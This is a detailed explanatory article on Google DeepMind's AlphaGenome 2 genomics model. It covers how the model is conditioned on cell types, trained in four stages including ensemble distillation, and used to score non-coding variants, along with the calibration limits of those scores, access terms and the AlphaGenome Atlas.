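Gayoso and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that used single-cell training or conditioning. Four trained models directly on single-cell data, three conditioned a model on a tissue, cell type or cell state, and one did both. Of the four conditioned models, two could predict unmeasured kinds of data and two could make predictions for samples outside the training set, including one that could do both. In Gayoso and colleagues' view, these models were not substantially more accurate than Borzoi and AlphaGenome 1.

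The ablation offers a partial explanation. Training on single-cell data provides separate measurements for each cell type, but a model with a fixed list of outputs still predicts all those cell types from one shared set of channels. Conditioning removes that constraint only in the layers after the condition enters, so a model that conditions only its last layers still has most of the same problem.

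How the condition enters the model may also matter. A common method is to attach the condition to a layer's input as extra numbers. Perez and colleagues point out that this amounts to an offset without a scale. In the HNF4A example, with the scale fixed at 1, the variant would lower the channel by 1.5 in both liver cells and neurons. Its effect could differ between the cells only through later operations that treat high and low values differently. A scale lets a single layer make the variant's effect depend on the cell.

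Gayoso and colleagues add that a model that distinguishes poorly among its training cells is also limited in what it can predict for new ones. If it barely distinguishes two kinds of immune cell in the training data, there is little reason to trust its prediction for a third kind that wasn't included.

Researchers who needed a cell type that AlphaGenome 1 lacked could also fine-tune the model on their own data. *Fine-tuning AlphaGenome in native JAX/Haiku*, a guide to doing so, notes that most research questions involve cell types, assays or organisms unlike those in the original training data. It recommends first checking whether the model already has a similar track. Fine-tuning adds the missing output, but researchers have to train again for each new dataset, and the new output still relies largely on what AlphaGenome 1 learned from bulk samples. AlphaGenome 2 predicted the effects of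 eQTLs better than fine-tuned versions of AlphaGenome 1 did.

### Predicting an assay that nobody has run

Since the output heads don't belong to particular conditions, users can combine any reference condition with almost any head. Google DeepMind notes that the model returns every readout of a requested output type, whether or not a laboratory has measured it in those cells. AlphaGenome 1 can't do this because its list of tracks is fixed.

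If a cell type has only single-cell expression data, the model learns that cell type's 256 numbers from errors in predicted expression, and learns the weights of the transcription-factor head from other conditions. It combines the two to predict where each factor binds in that cell type.

This works to the extent that numbers fitted to a cell's expression also describe its chromatin. We can expect some overlap because the same transcription factors shape both, but the overlap is incomplete. For example, some enhancers open before their gene becomes active, so two cell types can have similar expression but different chromatin.

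The model can learn much more from other conditions for some assays than for others. For accessibility, DNase-seq alone covers 330 human conditions, so the model has many examples of how open chromatin varies between cells. The 30 chemical marks have 1,183 human tracks, or about 39 per mark. Transcription factors average only 2.2 tracks each, and a few heavily studied factors probably raise that average, so many factors may have a single track. If a factor's only track comes from the leukaemia line K562, its predicted binding in a neuron is an extrapolation from one cancer cell line. On these numbers, imputed accessibility deserves more trust than imputed marks, and imputed binding deserves the least.

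Each track is labelled as observed or imputed. The catalogue of conditions, however, has only one entry per output type, which Google DeepMind marks as "observed" if at least one readout has been measured. Laboratories have measured few combinations of factor and condition, so nearly all the binding predictions for a condition with an "observed" entry are imputed. For chemical marks, an average of 5.4 of the 43 readouts have measured tracks. Users therefore need to check the label on the individual track to tell whether a prediction is observed or imputed.

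The label "supported" requires only some other informative measurement in the same condition. It does not measure accuracy, since a well-studied cell line and a rare cell type with one noisy pseudobulk can both get it.

The direct way to test imputation is to leave a measured track out of the training data, predict it, and compare the prediction with the measurement. The comparison needs a baseline, because much of the genome behaves the same way in most cells. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 regulatory elements are in the same state in liver cells as in most other cells. Copying the most common state from other cells would then be right for 90% of them without using any information about the liver. Imputation is useful only if it is more accurate than this baseline, and the 1,000 elements that differ are the ones to check.

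Even a model that passed this test could be wrong about variants. The stretches of DNA it must tell apart to predict a track usually differ in many ways, so it could predict tracks well and still respond incorrectly to a single changed letter. The main advances that Gayoso and colleagues report for variant effects concern gene expression and accessibility, so they only indirectly support imputed changes in chemical marks or transcription-factor binding. A laboratory can use a predicted loss of binding in an unmeasured cell type to help choose which factor to test there, but it still needs to run the test.

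## Training in four stages, and predicting for newly measured cells

Gayoso and colleagues trained AlphaGenome 2 in four stages. The first three produce a single model that makes predictions for the conditions in its catalogue. The fourth lets users replace the catalogue entry with expression data from their own cells. AlphaGenome 1 had two stages, pre-training and distillation, according to *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*.

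| Stage | What training adjusts | What stays fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | the whole network and the condition embeddings | nothing | eight models |
| Condition refinement | the condition embeddings and FiLM layers | the rest of each network | eight "teachers" |
| Distillation | the student | the teachers | one "student" |
| Post-training | the link from expression profiles to conditions | the student | a model that accepts new cells |

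### Eight models from eight random starts

A network's weights start as random numbers. In each step of pre-training, the model receives a stretch of DNA and a reference condition, and predicts the measurements laboratories have made in those cells. The training software compares the predictions with the measurements and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It adjusts the 256 numbers of the condition embedding in the same way.

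Gayoso and colleagues did this eight times, each time from a different random start. The eight models have the same design and training data but end up different, because many sets of weights fit the data about equally well.

For example, the DNA patterns that two transcription factors bind might almost always occur side by side in open enhancers. One model could rely on the first pattern, another on the second, and a third on both. All three would predict the accessibility of the reference genome correctly. But if a variant destroyed the first pattern, the first model would predict that the enhancer closes, the second would predict no change, and the third would predict something in between. The problem resembles linkage disequilibrium, but with patterns that occur together in one genome instead of variants that occur together in a population. The two patterns rarely occur apart in the reference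 genome, so more training on it may not show which model is right.

### Refining the conditions

In the second stage, Gayoso and colleagues froze most of each network and continued to train only the condition embeddings and the FiLM layers, which use these embeddings to scale and shift the network's channels.

One likely reason is that pre-training updates the shared weights at every step, but updates the embedding for a particular cell type only when that cell type comes up. If training drew evenly from 2,000 conditions, each embedding would receive one update for every 2,000 that the shared weights received. The network that interprets the embedding would also have changed considerably between one update and the next. Once the rest of the network is frozen, the embeddings can converge.

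Freezing also limits the damage from noisy data. A pseudobulk from only ten cells is unreliable, and if the whole network could change, training might distort how it processes DNA to fit the noise. In the second stage, data from such a cell type can change that cell type's 256 numbers and the FiLM layers, which are trained on all conditions, but not the filters that detect binding patterns.

### Why an average of eight predictions is steadier

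A user could now run all eight models and average the results. In a hypothetical example, a variant lowers a gene's expression in liver cells from 100 to 80.

| Teacher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sequence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With the variant | 69 | 88 | 76 | 91 | 73 | 82 | 95 | 74 | 81 |

The teachers' predictions are similar for the reference sequence, because they trained on it, but differ for the variant. A single teacher is typically off by about 9, while the average of their predictions is off by only 1, which is better than one should expect. If the errors are independent, averaging n models divides the typical error by √n, so eight models would reduce it from 9 to about 3.

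The teachers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since all eight learned from the same data. If σ is the typical error of one model and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the typical error of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 9 and ρ = 0.5, eight models give an error of about 6.8. Adding more models could not bring it below 6.4, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If all eight miss a distant enhancer, the average will miss it too.

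Eight teachers may be enough if their errors are correlated. AlphaGenome 1 had 64, according to *Dark DNA Unveiled*, an article on that model. By the same formula, going from eight teachers to 64 with ρ = 0.5 would reduce the error only from 6.8 to 6.4. If the errors were independent, it would fall from about 3 to about 1.

Averaging can also hide a correct prediction that only a few teachers make. If two teachers predict that expression falls from 100 to 60 and the other six predict no change, the average is 90. If those two are right, the average shows only a quarter of the true drop.

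### One student, trained on mutated DNA

Running all eight models would take 16 runs per variant for each condition instead of two, and AlphaGenome 2 already needs separate runs for every condition. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, 2026) describes AlphaGenome 1's solution, ensemble distillation, as a way to get the ensemble's accuracy without all the computation of running every model. In AlphaGenome 2's version, a single student with the same architecture as the teachers learns to reproduce their average prediction.

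Distillation has to average the teachers' predictions rather than their weights or embeddings, because the teachers started from different random numbers. The seventeenth number in one teacher's liver embedding, for example, has no particular relation to the seventeenth number in another's. Distillation produces one network with one set of embeddings, which also simplifies the last stage, where new cells have to fit into a single system of conditions.

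During distillation, the student receives DNA sequences with random mutations. Ordinary training can't use such sequences, because no laboratory has measured cells that carry them. Adam Kosiorek, who worked on both models, describes in the abstract of an invited keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR how AlphaGenome 1 was trained on just two independent examples, the human and mouse reference genomes. The teachers, however, can make predictions for any sequence, and the student is trained to match their average.

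In the table above, a student trained only on the reference sequence could match the teachers' average of 100 perfectly and still predict 69 or 95 for the variant, because nothing in its training would favour 81. A student trained on mutated copies must also match the teachers' average on altered sequences. Those copies don't cover every possible variant, but they include many broken and newly created binding patterns in many surroundings, which makes them much closer to the student's eventual task than the reference genome is.

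The targets are also less noisy than the original measurements. A pseudobulk includes random variation in which molecules the experiment captured, and averaging the teachers' predictions smooths out much of it. But the targets for mutated DNA are still predictions, so distillation adds no new evidence about what any variant does, and the student model also learns the mistakes its teachers share.

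### Compressing a cell's expression into 256 numbers

After distillation, the student can predict only for conditions that have an embedding in its table. To extend it to other cells, Gayoso and colleagues trained an autoencoder on over 100 million expression profiles from single human cells.

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Its first half, the encoder, turns a cell's expression profile into a short list of numbers. Its second half, the decoder, produces an approximate copy of the profile from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy.

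Google DeepMind's documentation shows that the cell encoder's list has 256 numbers. A profile covers roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 78 for each number, so the encoder can't store each gene separately. It has to rely on genes' activity rising and falling together. If 300 genes become more active whenever a T cell is activated, one number that records the degree of activation lets the decoder approximately restore the activity of all 300.

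This also helps with the zeros in single-cell data. If the experiment missed one of the 300 genes in a cell but detected many of the others, the encoder can still identify the cell as activated. It doesn't have the capacity to record which molecules were missed by chance.

The autoencoder doesn't need cell labels, because the profile is both the input and the target. It therefore avoids a problem with the reference conditions, whose boundaries depend on how cells were labelled in each study. It can also represent unnamed intermediate states, such as that of a cell halfway through activation.

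### Connecting the encoder to the DNA model

The student can't use the encoder's output directly. Its condition embeddings also consist of 256 numbers, but they were learned in a different network for a different purpose. Gayoso and colleagues therefore added an adapter, a small two-layer network that converts the encoder's output into a condition embedding. If the adapter's middle layer also has 256 units, it contains only about 130,000 weights.

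They trained this connection on single-cell profiles while keeping the student frozen, so the adapter can succeed only by producing embeddings that the student already turns into the right predictions. An embedding for a liver cell, for example, must lead the student to predict that liver genes are active.

Freezing the student preserves what it learned in the first three stages, so its predictions for reference conditions don't change. Single-cell profiles are noisy and contain only RNA, and training the student further on them alone could have worsened its predictions of chromatin or splicing.

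The table of reference conditions lists separate points, but the encoder and adapter can compute an embedding for any expression profile without further training, even one from a cell that was not in the training data. Suppose one channel in the student responds to the binding pattern of AP-1, a group of transcription factors that become active when T cells are activated. Its scale might be 0.2 for resting T cells and 0.8 for activated ones. A new sample of partly activated cells might get an embedding between the two and a scale of 0.5. A variant that lowers the channel's value by 1.5 would then lower the signal by 0.3 in resting cells, 0.75 in the new cells and 1.2 in fully activated cells.

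The new cells have to use regulatory patterns that the student has already learned, because a condition's embedding can strengthen or weaken the student's existing channels relative to one another but can't create a new one. If a rare cell depends on a transcription factor that played no part in any of the training conditions, the student probably has no channel for that factor's binding pattern.

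Nagai and colleagues consider conditioning on embeddings of cell state more flexible than using a fixed list of outputs, but they note that current models of single-cell expression capture a cell's identity better than its dynamics or its response to a disturbance. An embedding might show that a cell is a T cell but not how a drug has changed it. They propose a loop in which one model predicts how a change in DNA alters a gene's expression, a second predicts how the rest of the cell responds, and the first then uses the updated cell state.

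AlphaGenome 2 models only one direction of that loop, from the cell's gene expression to how the cell reads its DNA. If a variant halves a transcription factor's expression, the expression of the genes the factor controls should change too, even on other chromosomes. The model doesn't account for these changes because the user supplies the same condition with and without the variant. It predicts how a variant affects genes in the surrounding million letters of DNA, assuming the rest of the cell stays the same.

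### How to use the model on new cells

Google DeepMind advises users to start with a reference condition, which it says covers most uses. Supplying cells makes sense when the catalogue has no close match or doesn't separate the state of interest, such as a T cell during an infection. The method works only with human scRNA-seq data, so for mouse cells users have to choose from the catalogue.

The procedure is as follows.

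1. The user selects cells that share one type and state, usually by grouping the cells in a dataset and checking their marker genes.
2. The user passes the expression profiles of up to 256 of these cells to the model in one call and gives the new condition a name.
3. The cell encoder and the adapter turn the profiles into a condition embedding.
4. The user chooses a stretch of DNA and the types of output, and the student makes its predictions as it would for a reference condition.

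The outputs can include kinds of data that nobody has measured in those cells, such as chromatin accessibility. To compare two states, the user supplies two sets of cells. A single call accepts only one condition, but Google DeepMind provides functions that process a list of conditions.

Even with the limit of 256 cells, an experiment can provide enough RNA molecules to estimate a gene's expression reasonably well. If it captures 5,000 molecules per cell, 256 cells provide 1.28 million. A gene that accounts for 100 molecules per million would be counted about 128 times, with an error of roughly 9%. The error in the embedding should be smaller where many genes change together, because the encoder combines them. If the dataset contains thousands of suitable cells, the user can draw several random sets of 256 and check whether the predictions agree.

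### What can go wrong with the cells

The same comparison of random sets reveals when there are too few cells. With only ten cells, chance strongly affects which genes appear active. If the user splits the cells into two random halves and a variant's predicted effect differs greatly between them, the prediction depends on sampling noise. Close agreement suggests that sampling noise has little effect, but it doesn't rule out other errors, which both halves would share.

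A mixture of cell types causes a different problem. If a quarter of the supposed T cells are actually monocytes, another kind of white blood cell, the resulting condition may describe a cell that doesn't exist. One sign would be predicted activity for the marker genes of both types. A more direct check is to look at the embeddings, which the software can return for each cell. Two types should form two clusters, and the user can then run the model on each cluster separately. Droplets that trapped two cells are harder to recognise because their profiles are already mixtures, so their embeddings will tend to lie between the clusters.

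Batch effects show up when cells group by laboratory, donor or day of processing instead of by type. The encoder was trained on data from many laboratories and may have learned to remove some common technical differences, but an encoder that removes too much would also erase real differences between patients. The safest comparison is between states measured in the same experiment, where most technical effects apply to both. If one laboratory processed all the patient samples and another processed all the healthy ones, inspecting the embeddings cannot separate the effects of the disease from those of the laboratory.

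Failures are hardest to notice when a cell's state is far from the training data. The model will still return 256 numbers and a full set of plausible tracks, but these may describe the nearest familiar cell type instead. For example, an unfamiliar tumour cell might get the predictions for the healthy tissue it came from.

Users can test for this by comparing the gene expression they have already measured in their cells with the model's predictions from the reference sequence. The comparison should focus on differences between states, since most genes behave alike in most cells and a high overall correlation is easy to get. If a gene is eight times as active in diseased cells as in healthy ones and the model predicts almost no difference, either the condition doesn't capture the disease state or the student hasn't learned how the relevant DNA responds to it. A match is less conclusive than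 a mismatch, because the condition came from the same expression data. It shows that information about the state reached the student, but not that the student predicts variant effects correctly in that state.

### T cells from a vaccine study

Google DeepMind demonstrated the method on single-cell data that was new to the model, from a study of a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine. Лищук (2026), in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2*, reports that the model distinguished vaccine-activated T cells from resting ones and predicted that a variant linked to severe COVID-19 disrupts gene activity more strongly in the activated cells.

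The first result is less surprising than the second, because activation changes the expression of many genes and those changes were in the data the model received. A standard method for grouping cells could probably have separated the two states as well. But the result confirms that the difference between the states remains after the data is compressed to 256 numbers and converted by the adapter.

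The second result requires the model to combine the cell state with the DNA. The vaccine data contain no direct information about what the variant does in either state, unless the study included enough donors with and without it. The student has to detect which pattern the variant alters, and the condition has to increase the weight of that pattern in activated cells.

The stronger effect is a prediction, and a researcher could test it by editing the variant into T cells, activating half of them and measuring the gene's expression in both groups. T cells suit this test because they are easy to obtain from blood and to activate in a dish. They are also among the most thoroughly sampled human cells, so the demonstration, despite using a new dataset, is weaker evidence about cells from a tissue that has hardly been sampled.

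### Comparison with models trained on the target data

Gayoso and colleagues found that AlphaGenome 2, with conditions inferred from expression data, outperformed two specialised models. One would expect the specialised models to have an advantage, because they had trained directly on datasets from the same donors. Both learned from single-cell data, and one also takes the cell as an input.

A laboratory that has just sequenced cells from a new set of patients can get predictions for those cells without the computing equipment and expertise that training requires. For now, it has little choice but to use the model without training it, because Google DeepMind offers AlphaGenome 2 only as an online service. The company plans to release the code and weights when the paper appears in a journal.

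However, the comparison is between complete systems, which differ in much more than how they represent a cell. AlphaGenome 2 was trained on bulk data and 36 single-cell studies, and its student model was distilled from the average of eight teacher models. A specialised model trained on one dataset has far fewer cell types from which to learn what a binding pattern does. AlphaGenome 2 could therefore perform better because it interprets DNA better, even if its inferred conditions described the new cells less accurately than direct training would.

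One could test how inferring the condition affects prediction accuracy by keeping the DNA model the same and changing only the source of the condition. For a cell type in the catalogue, the test would compare predictions from the trained reference embedding with those from an embedding that the encoder computes from similar cells. For a new cell type, one could train an embedding on the new data with everything else frozen, as in the second stage, and compare it with the encoder's. If the trained embedding did much better, fine-tuning would still be worthwhile for laboratories with the resources to do it.

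## How to score a variant, step by step

Suppose a GWAS has linked an inflammatory disease to a stretch of non-coding DNA, and a researcher suspects that one variant there acts in T cells. To test this with AlphaGenome 2, the researcher enters the variant's position, its two DNA letters and a condition. The model makes one prediction for each letter, and a scoring formula reduces the difference between the predictions to a few numbers. Judging whether a score is large is harder than calculating it.

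### Placing the variant

The software cuts a million-letter window out of the reference genome, usually with the variant in the middle. In Google DeepMind's guide to AlphaGenome 1, the window around the *APOL4* variant contains 37 genes. If the suspected target gene lies 600,000 letters away, a window centred on the variant misses it, so the researcher can move the window's centre to a point between the variant and the gene to include both.

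The position must refer to hg38, the version of the human reference genome that the model uses. Many older papers give positions in hg19. C228T, a common cancer mutation in the promoter of the gene *TERT*, is at position 1,295,228 on chromosome 5 in hg19 and at 1,295,113 in hg38. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a July preprint, reports that AlphaGenome 1's interface accepted the old position and returned a score without an error message, although hg38 has a different letter there. AlphaGenome 2 has the same problem because, according to Google DeepMind, its prediction function inserts the user's letters whether or not the reference letter matches the genome. The researcher should therefore check the reference letter first.

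Insertions and deletions shift all the DNA that follows, so the software lines up the two predictions before comparing them. It represents an insertion by the highest predicted value among the inserted letters and fills a deletion with zeros.

### Making the two predictions

The researcher selects a T-cell entry from the catalogue or, if none fits, supplies expression profiles from suitable cells. The model uses the same condition for both letters.

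The model receives only one sequence, so its prediction for the alternative letter is best read as describing cells that carry the letter on both copies of the chromosome. Most carriers of a rare variant have it on only one copy. If the predicted expression of a gene rises from 40 to 50 and the two copies act independently, expression in these carriers should be about 45, a rise of 12.5% instead of 25%.

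### Reducing the difference to a score

Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives the formulas. For gene expression, the score is

ln(A + 0.001) − ln(R + 0.001)

where A is the prediction with the alternative letter and R is the prediction with the reference letter. For bulk data, each is the average signal over the gene's exons, the parts that remain in the finished RNA. For single-cell data, each is the gene's predicted expression in counts per million.

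For chromatin accessibility, the score is

log₂((A + 1) / (R + 1))

Here A and R are sums of the predicted signal in a window centred on the variant. The window is 501 letters wide for bulk data and 1,201 for single-cell data, so the score reflects only the predicted signal close to the variant.

If R is 40 and A is 50, a rise of 25%, the plain log₂ ratio is 0.32. The accessibility score is 0.31, because adding 1 to both numbers shrinks the ratio slightly. The expression score is 0.22, because it uses the natural logarithm. The same change has a different score in each modality, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Both formulas treat rises and falls symmetrically, so a change from 50 to 40 has an expression score of −0.22.

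The added constants avoid taking the logarithm of zero, but they also affect how weak signals score. In the accessibility formula, a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 is again 25% but scores only 0.10, so tiny signals can't produce large scores. The constant for expression is too small to do this. If a gene's predicted level rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 counts per million, the score is 0.24, higher than for the rise from 40 to 50, although the gene is practically off at both levels.

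To catch such cases, the researcher can request an "active-allele" score, which is the higher of the two predictions instead of their difference. If this score is close to zero, the gene or enhancer is inactive with either allele, and the log ratio means little.

For accessibility, the recommended score sums the signals across the window before taking the logarithm. The order matters because taking the logarithm at each letter first makes a small change at a position with almost no signal count as much as a doubling of the main peak. Suppose a window has only two letters, with signals of 39 and 1, and the variant raises the second signal to 3. Summing first, then adding 1 to each total, gives log₂(43/41), or 0.07. Adding 1 to each signal and taking the logarithm at each letter before summing gives 1.

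AlphaGenome 2 keeps AlphaGenome 1's approach to bulk expression. Google DeepMind's *alphagenome.models.variant_scorers.GeneMaskLFCScorer*, a reference page for AlphaGenome 1, describes the same log ratio over a gene's exons. The AlphaGenome 1 guide also gives a 501-letter window for accessibility. The scores for single-cell data and DNA methylation are new, and other modalities have their own formulas.

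| Measurement | Where the software looks | How it compares the predictions | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription-factor binding | 501 letters around the variant | log₂ ratio of sums | yes |
| Marks on DNA-packaging proteins | 2,001 letters around the variant | log₂ ratio of sums | yes |
| DNA methylation | CpG sites within 1,201 letters | difference in log odds at each site | yes |
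| Where RNA can be cut, and how often the cell does so | the whole gene | largest absolute difference | no |
| Which cut sites the cell joins | the gene's main cut sites | largest absolute log ratio | no |
| Contacts between distant DNA | one million letters | average absolute difference | no |

A splicing score can show that a variant changes splicing but not whether the cell uses a site more or less, so the researcher has to look at the two tracks. The methylation score leaves out any CpG site that the variant creates or destroys and counts only the effect on neighbouring CpGs.

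### Comparing a second cell type

To test whether an effect is specific to T cells, the researcher has to repeat the procedure in at least one other condition. The invented values below compare T cells with monocytes.

| | Reference letter | Alternative letter | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T cells, expression | 40 | 50 | +25% | 0.22 |
| T cells, accessibility | 40 | 50 | +25% | 0.31 |
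| Monocytes, expression | 40 | 40.8 | +2% | 0.02 |
| Monocytes, accessibility | 3 | 3.1 | +3% | 0.04 |

The gene is equally active in both cell types, but the DNA around the variant is open only in T cells. One explanation is that the variant strengthens an enhancer that monocytes do not use. The difference between the two expression scores, 0.20, measures how specific the effect is. It means the variant raises expression in T cells from the monocyte level to 1.23 times that level.

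A log ratio ignores the starting level. If a third cell type went from 4 to 5 counts per million, it would also score 0.22, but it would gain only 1 count per million, while the T cells gained 10. Which change matters more for the disease depends on the biology and can't be determined from the score.

A researcher who suspects that a variant acts in one kind of T cell needs to compare it with another kind, because a difference from monocytes may be common to all T cells. It is also safer to use the same kind of track for both cell types, since comparing a nucleus track with a whole-cell track could introduce a difference unrelated to cell type.

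### Choosing a modality and a gene

For a variant in a suspected enhancer, accessibility indicates whether the enhancer itself changes, and expression indicates which gene responds. If only accessibility changes, the variant may still matter, because the model often misses the link between a distant enhancer and its gene. If only expression changes, the variant may be acting through the RNA, for example by changing its splicing.

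Google DeepMind recommends scoring a variant's effect on splicing by adding three numbers: the largest score for cut sites, the largest score for how often the cell uses them, and one fifth of the largest score for the junctions between them. Dividing by five presumably keeps the junction score, a log ratio with no upper limit, from outweighing the other two, which cannot exceed 1. Google DeepMind also advises using conditions with measured splicing or full-length RNA data. That excludes many of the cell types known only from single-cell experiments, so a researcher may have to score splicing in a related tissue.

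The researcher should choose the gene and the cell type before looking at the scores. AlphaGenome 1 produces so many scores per variant that the largest will probably look impressive even if the variant does nothing. For the *APOL4* variant, 37 genes and 667 expression tracks give 24,679 expression scores before any filtering, and Google DeepMind's *Scoring and visualizing a single variant* lists 38,357 scores for it across all modalities. In Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring*, four variants produce 121,956 scores, of which only 524 concern T cells.

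AlphaGenome 2 requires the user to choose a condition at the start, which encourages a specific hypothesis. But a researcher who tries 50 conditions and reports only the best one is still choosing a result after seeing the scores. If the target gene is unknown, every active gene in the window is a candidate. The highest score is a reason to investigate that gene, but it doesn't establish that the gene is the target.

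A high score is more convincing if the variant lies in a recognisable binding pattern. To look for one, the researcher can score every possible single-letter change around the variant, a method called in silico mutagenesis. In the guide to AlphaGenome 1, this covers 256 positions with three alternative letters at each, or 768 variants. Positions where any change has a large effect tend to form the pattern that a transcription factor recognises. If the variant lies in such a pattern, the researcher can check whether T cells make that factor.

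### Raw scores and ranks

AlphaGenome 1 reports each raw score along with its rank among the scores of a background set of common variants. The rank runs from about −1 for the largest decreases to 1 for the largest increases. Google DeepMind shows both numbers for the *APOL4* variant's effect on accessibility.

| Cell type | Raw score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| B cell | 0.032 | 0.74 |
| Natural killer cell | −0.032 | −0.85 |
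| T cell | −0.102 | −0.97 |
| CD4-positive T cell | −0.113 | −0.96 |

The scores for B cells and natural killer cells are equally large, but the one for natural killer cells is more unusual. The score for CD4-positive T cells is larger than the one for T cells in general but ranks slightly lower. Tracks differ in how much their scores vary, and the rank corrects for this.

A high rank does not imply a large effect, since most common variants barely change anything. In the guide's example, one gene in the same window has a rank of 0.99 in the kidney, but its raw score is 0.0077, a predicted rise of only 0.8%. A rank is also not the probability that a variant is causal, since 10,000 of every million common variants are in the top 1% by definition.

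AlphaGenome 2 reports only raw scores. To rank a suspected variant, a researcher can score, say, 1,000 common variants in the same condition and with the same formula. If 12 of them have scores at least as large as the suspected variant's, the suspected variant ranks in about the top 1.2%. This takes 2,000 model runs per condition, two for each variant. The common variants should be about as far from their genes as the suspected variant is from its own, because distance strongly affects the size of the expression score.

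### Why no single cut-off works

In September 2025, a member of the AlphaGenome team told users that the team did "not have a recommended cutoff" above which a variant counts as having an effect, and added that calibration might differ between classes of variants and between modalities.

The July preprint tested whether a raw score from AlphaGenome 1 means the same thing in different parts of the genome. It used earlier reporter assays of every possible single-letter change in a set of regulatory elements. The comparison covers 20,549 variants in 15 elements. Eight are promoters, and the other seven lie about 10,000 to 335,000 letters from the start of their gene.

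For each element, the preprint divides the spread of the predicted effects by the spread of the measured ones. The two are in different units, but if the model's scale were consistent, the ratio would be the same for every element. Instead, it ranges from 0.03 to 5.79, with a median of 2.26 for the promoters and 0.10 for elements at least 10,000 letters away. The last column of the table, calculated from the preprint's figures, is a score of 0.1 divided by the typical predicted spread.

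| Element | Letters from gene start | Measured spread | Predicted spread | Ratio | Score of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* promoter | 47 | 0.119 | 0.687 | 5.79 | 0.15 times |
| *LDLR* promoter | 79 | 0.237 | 0.137 | 0.58 | 0.7 times |
| *SORT1* enhancer | 122,967 | 0.237 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 12.5 times |

A score of 0.1 is ordinary at the *HBB* promoter but extreme at the *SORT1* enhancer. A threshold high enough for promoters would miss almost everything in distant enhancers, and lowering it to suit those enhancers would flag most of the variants in some promoters.

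When the preprint ranks all 20,549 variants together by the size of their raw scores, a variant with a measured effect outranks one without in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The preprint attributes this mainly to the inconsistent scale, but adjusting each score to its own element raised the figure only to 59%, a gain that could be due to chance. Another cause seems to be that the predictions rank variants poorly within most elements, which a better scale would not fix. The median correlation with the measured effects is 0.19, and none of the seven distant elements exceeds 0.26.

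The preprint also emphasizes C228T, which had the strongest measured effect of 777 variants in the *TERT* promoter but came 14th in AlphaGenome 1's ranking. The model predicted the direction of its effect correctly and still ranked it in the top 2%, so a researcher working down the list would soon reach it.

The experiments are an imperfect standard for distant enhancers because they place the enhancer close to a reporter gene. The model predicts the effect on the natural gene, which for *SORT1* is 123,000 letters away. The effect is likely to be smaller at that distance, so some of the mismatch may reflect a true difference. Some of it is probably model error, because AlphaGenome 1 is known to be weak on distant enhancers. The preprint also took the largest score from about 400 expression tracks instead of the track closest to the cells in each experiment.

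AlphaGenome 2 avoids this last problem because the user scores the variant in one chosen condition. But it still expresses the effect as a log ratio over the whole gene, with no correction for distance. Until someone repeats the test, it is safest to assume that its expression scores also shrink too fast with distance, and to compare a variant only with others at a similar distance.

Accessibility scores should be easier than expression scores to compare between variants at different distances from a gene. In the preprint's separate set of 4,800 control variants, the spread of AlphaGenome 1's expression scores fell about 25-fold between the promoter and 100,000 letters away, while the spread of its accessibility scores only halved. The accessibility window is centred on the variant, so the prediction doesn't depend on the model linking the variant to a distant gene.

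### Access, licence and computing cost

Researchers can use AlphaGenome 2 for free through an online interface for non-commercial work. 凤凰网 reports that commercial access is in a limited preview, and Google DeepMind directs companies to its cloud service. Users may not train other machine-learning models on the outputs. AlphaGenome 1's weights are available for non-commercial use, but until Google DeepMind releases AlphaGenome 2's weights, laboratories have to send their variants to the company's servers, which may prevent them from using some patient data.

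The terms also forbid using the scores for clinical decisions. For variants that change a protein, researchers have calibrated several predictors against ClinVar, a database of variants and their medical interpretations, so that a given score corresponds to a given strength of evidence. According to the preprint, AlphaGenome has no such calibration. A doctor therefore can't treat a score of 0.22 as evidence for or against a diagnosis.

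The main cost for most users is the number of runs, which for AlphaGenome 2 grows with the number of conditions.

| Task | Runs, AlphaGenome 1 | Runs, AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One variant in two cell types | 2 | 4 |
| 40 linked variants in ten cell types | 80 | 800 |
| 9 billion variants in every available cell type | 18 billion | 35 trillion |

The last figure assumes the 1,943 human conditions with single-cell expression data. The first two tasks are easily feasible. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, written for the first model, describes the free service as suitable for thousands of predictions but probably not for more than a million. If the same holds for AlphaGenome 2, and each variant in each condition counts as one prediction, a million predictions would cover only about 500 variants across those conditions.

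### AlphaGenome Atlas

For single-letter variants, a researcher can look up AlphaGenome 1's predictions instead of running the model. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) introduced a database that covers all of the roughly 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. It came out on 8 September 2026, two months before AlphaGenome 2.

The release dates alone could explain why the Atlas uses AlphaGenome 1, but computing time may be another reason. Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 1 scores a variant in under a second on an H100, a powerful AI chip. At one second each, 9 billion variants would take 1,000 such chips about three and a half months. If AlphaGenome 2 took as long for each condition, covering all 1,943 conditions would take the same chips about 550 years. Gayoso and colleagues instead precomputed AlphaGenome 2 scores for about 7 million variants,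 fewer than one in a thousand of those in the Atlas.

According to Google DeepMind, the Atlas contains thousands of predictions for each variant, across hundreds of human and mouse tissues and cell types. It also condenses them into a single number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. Scientific American reports that this score combines AlphaGenome's predictions with those of AlphaMissense, a model of changes in proteins. It also reports that commercial users have to license the Atlas. Switzerland Omics (2026) describes the main download as an 88.5-gigabyte table with raw and PHRED-scaled AVI scores. By the usual convention, a PHRED-scaled score of 10 marks the top 10% of variants, 20 the top 1% and 30 the top 0.1%.

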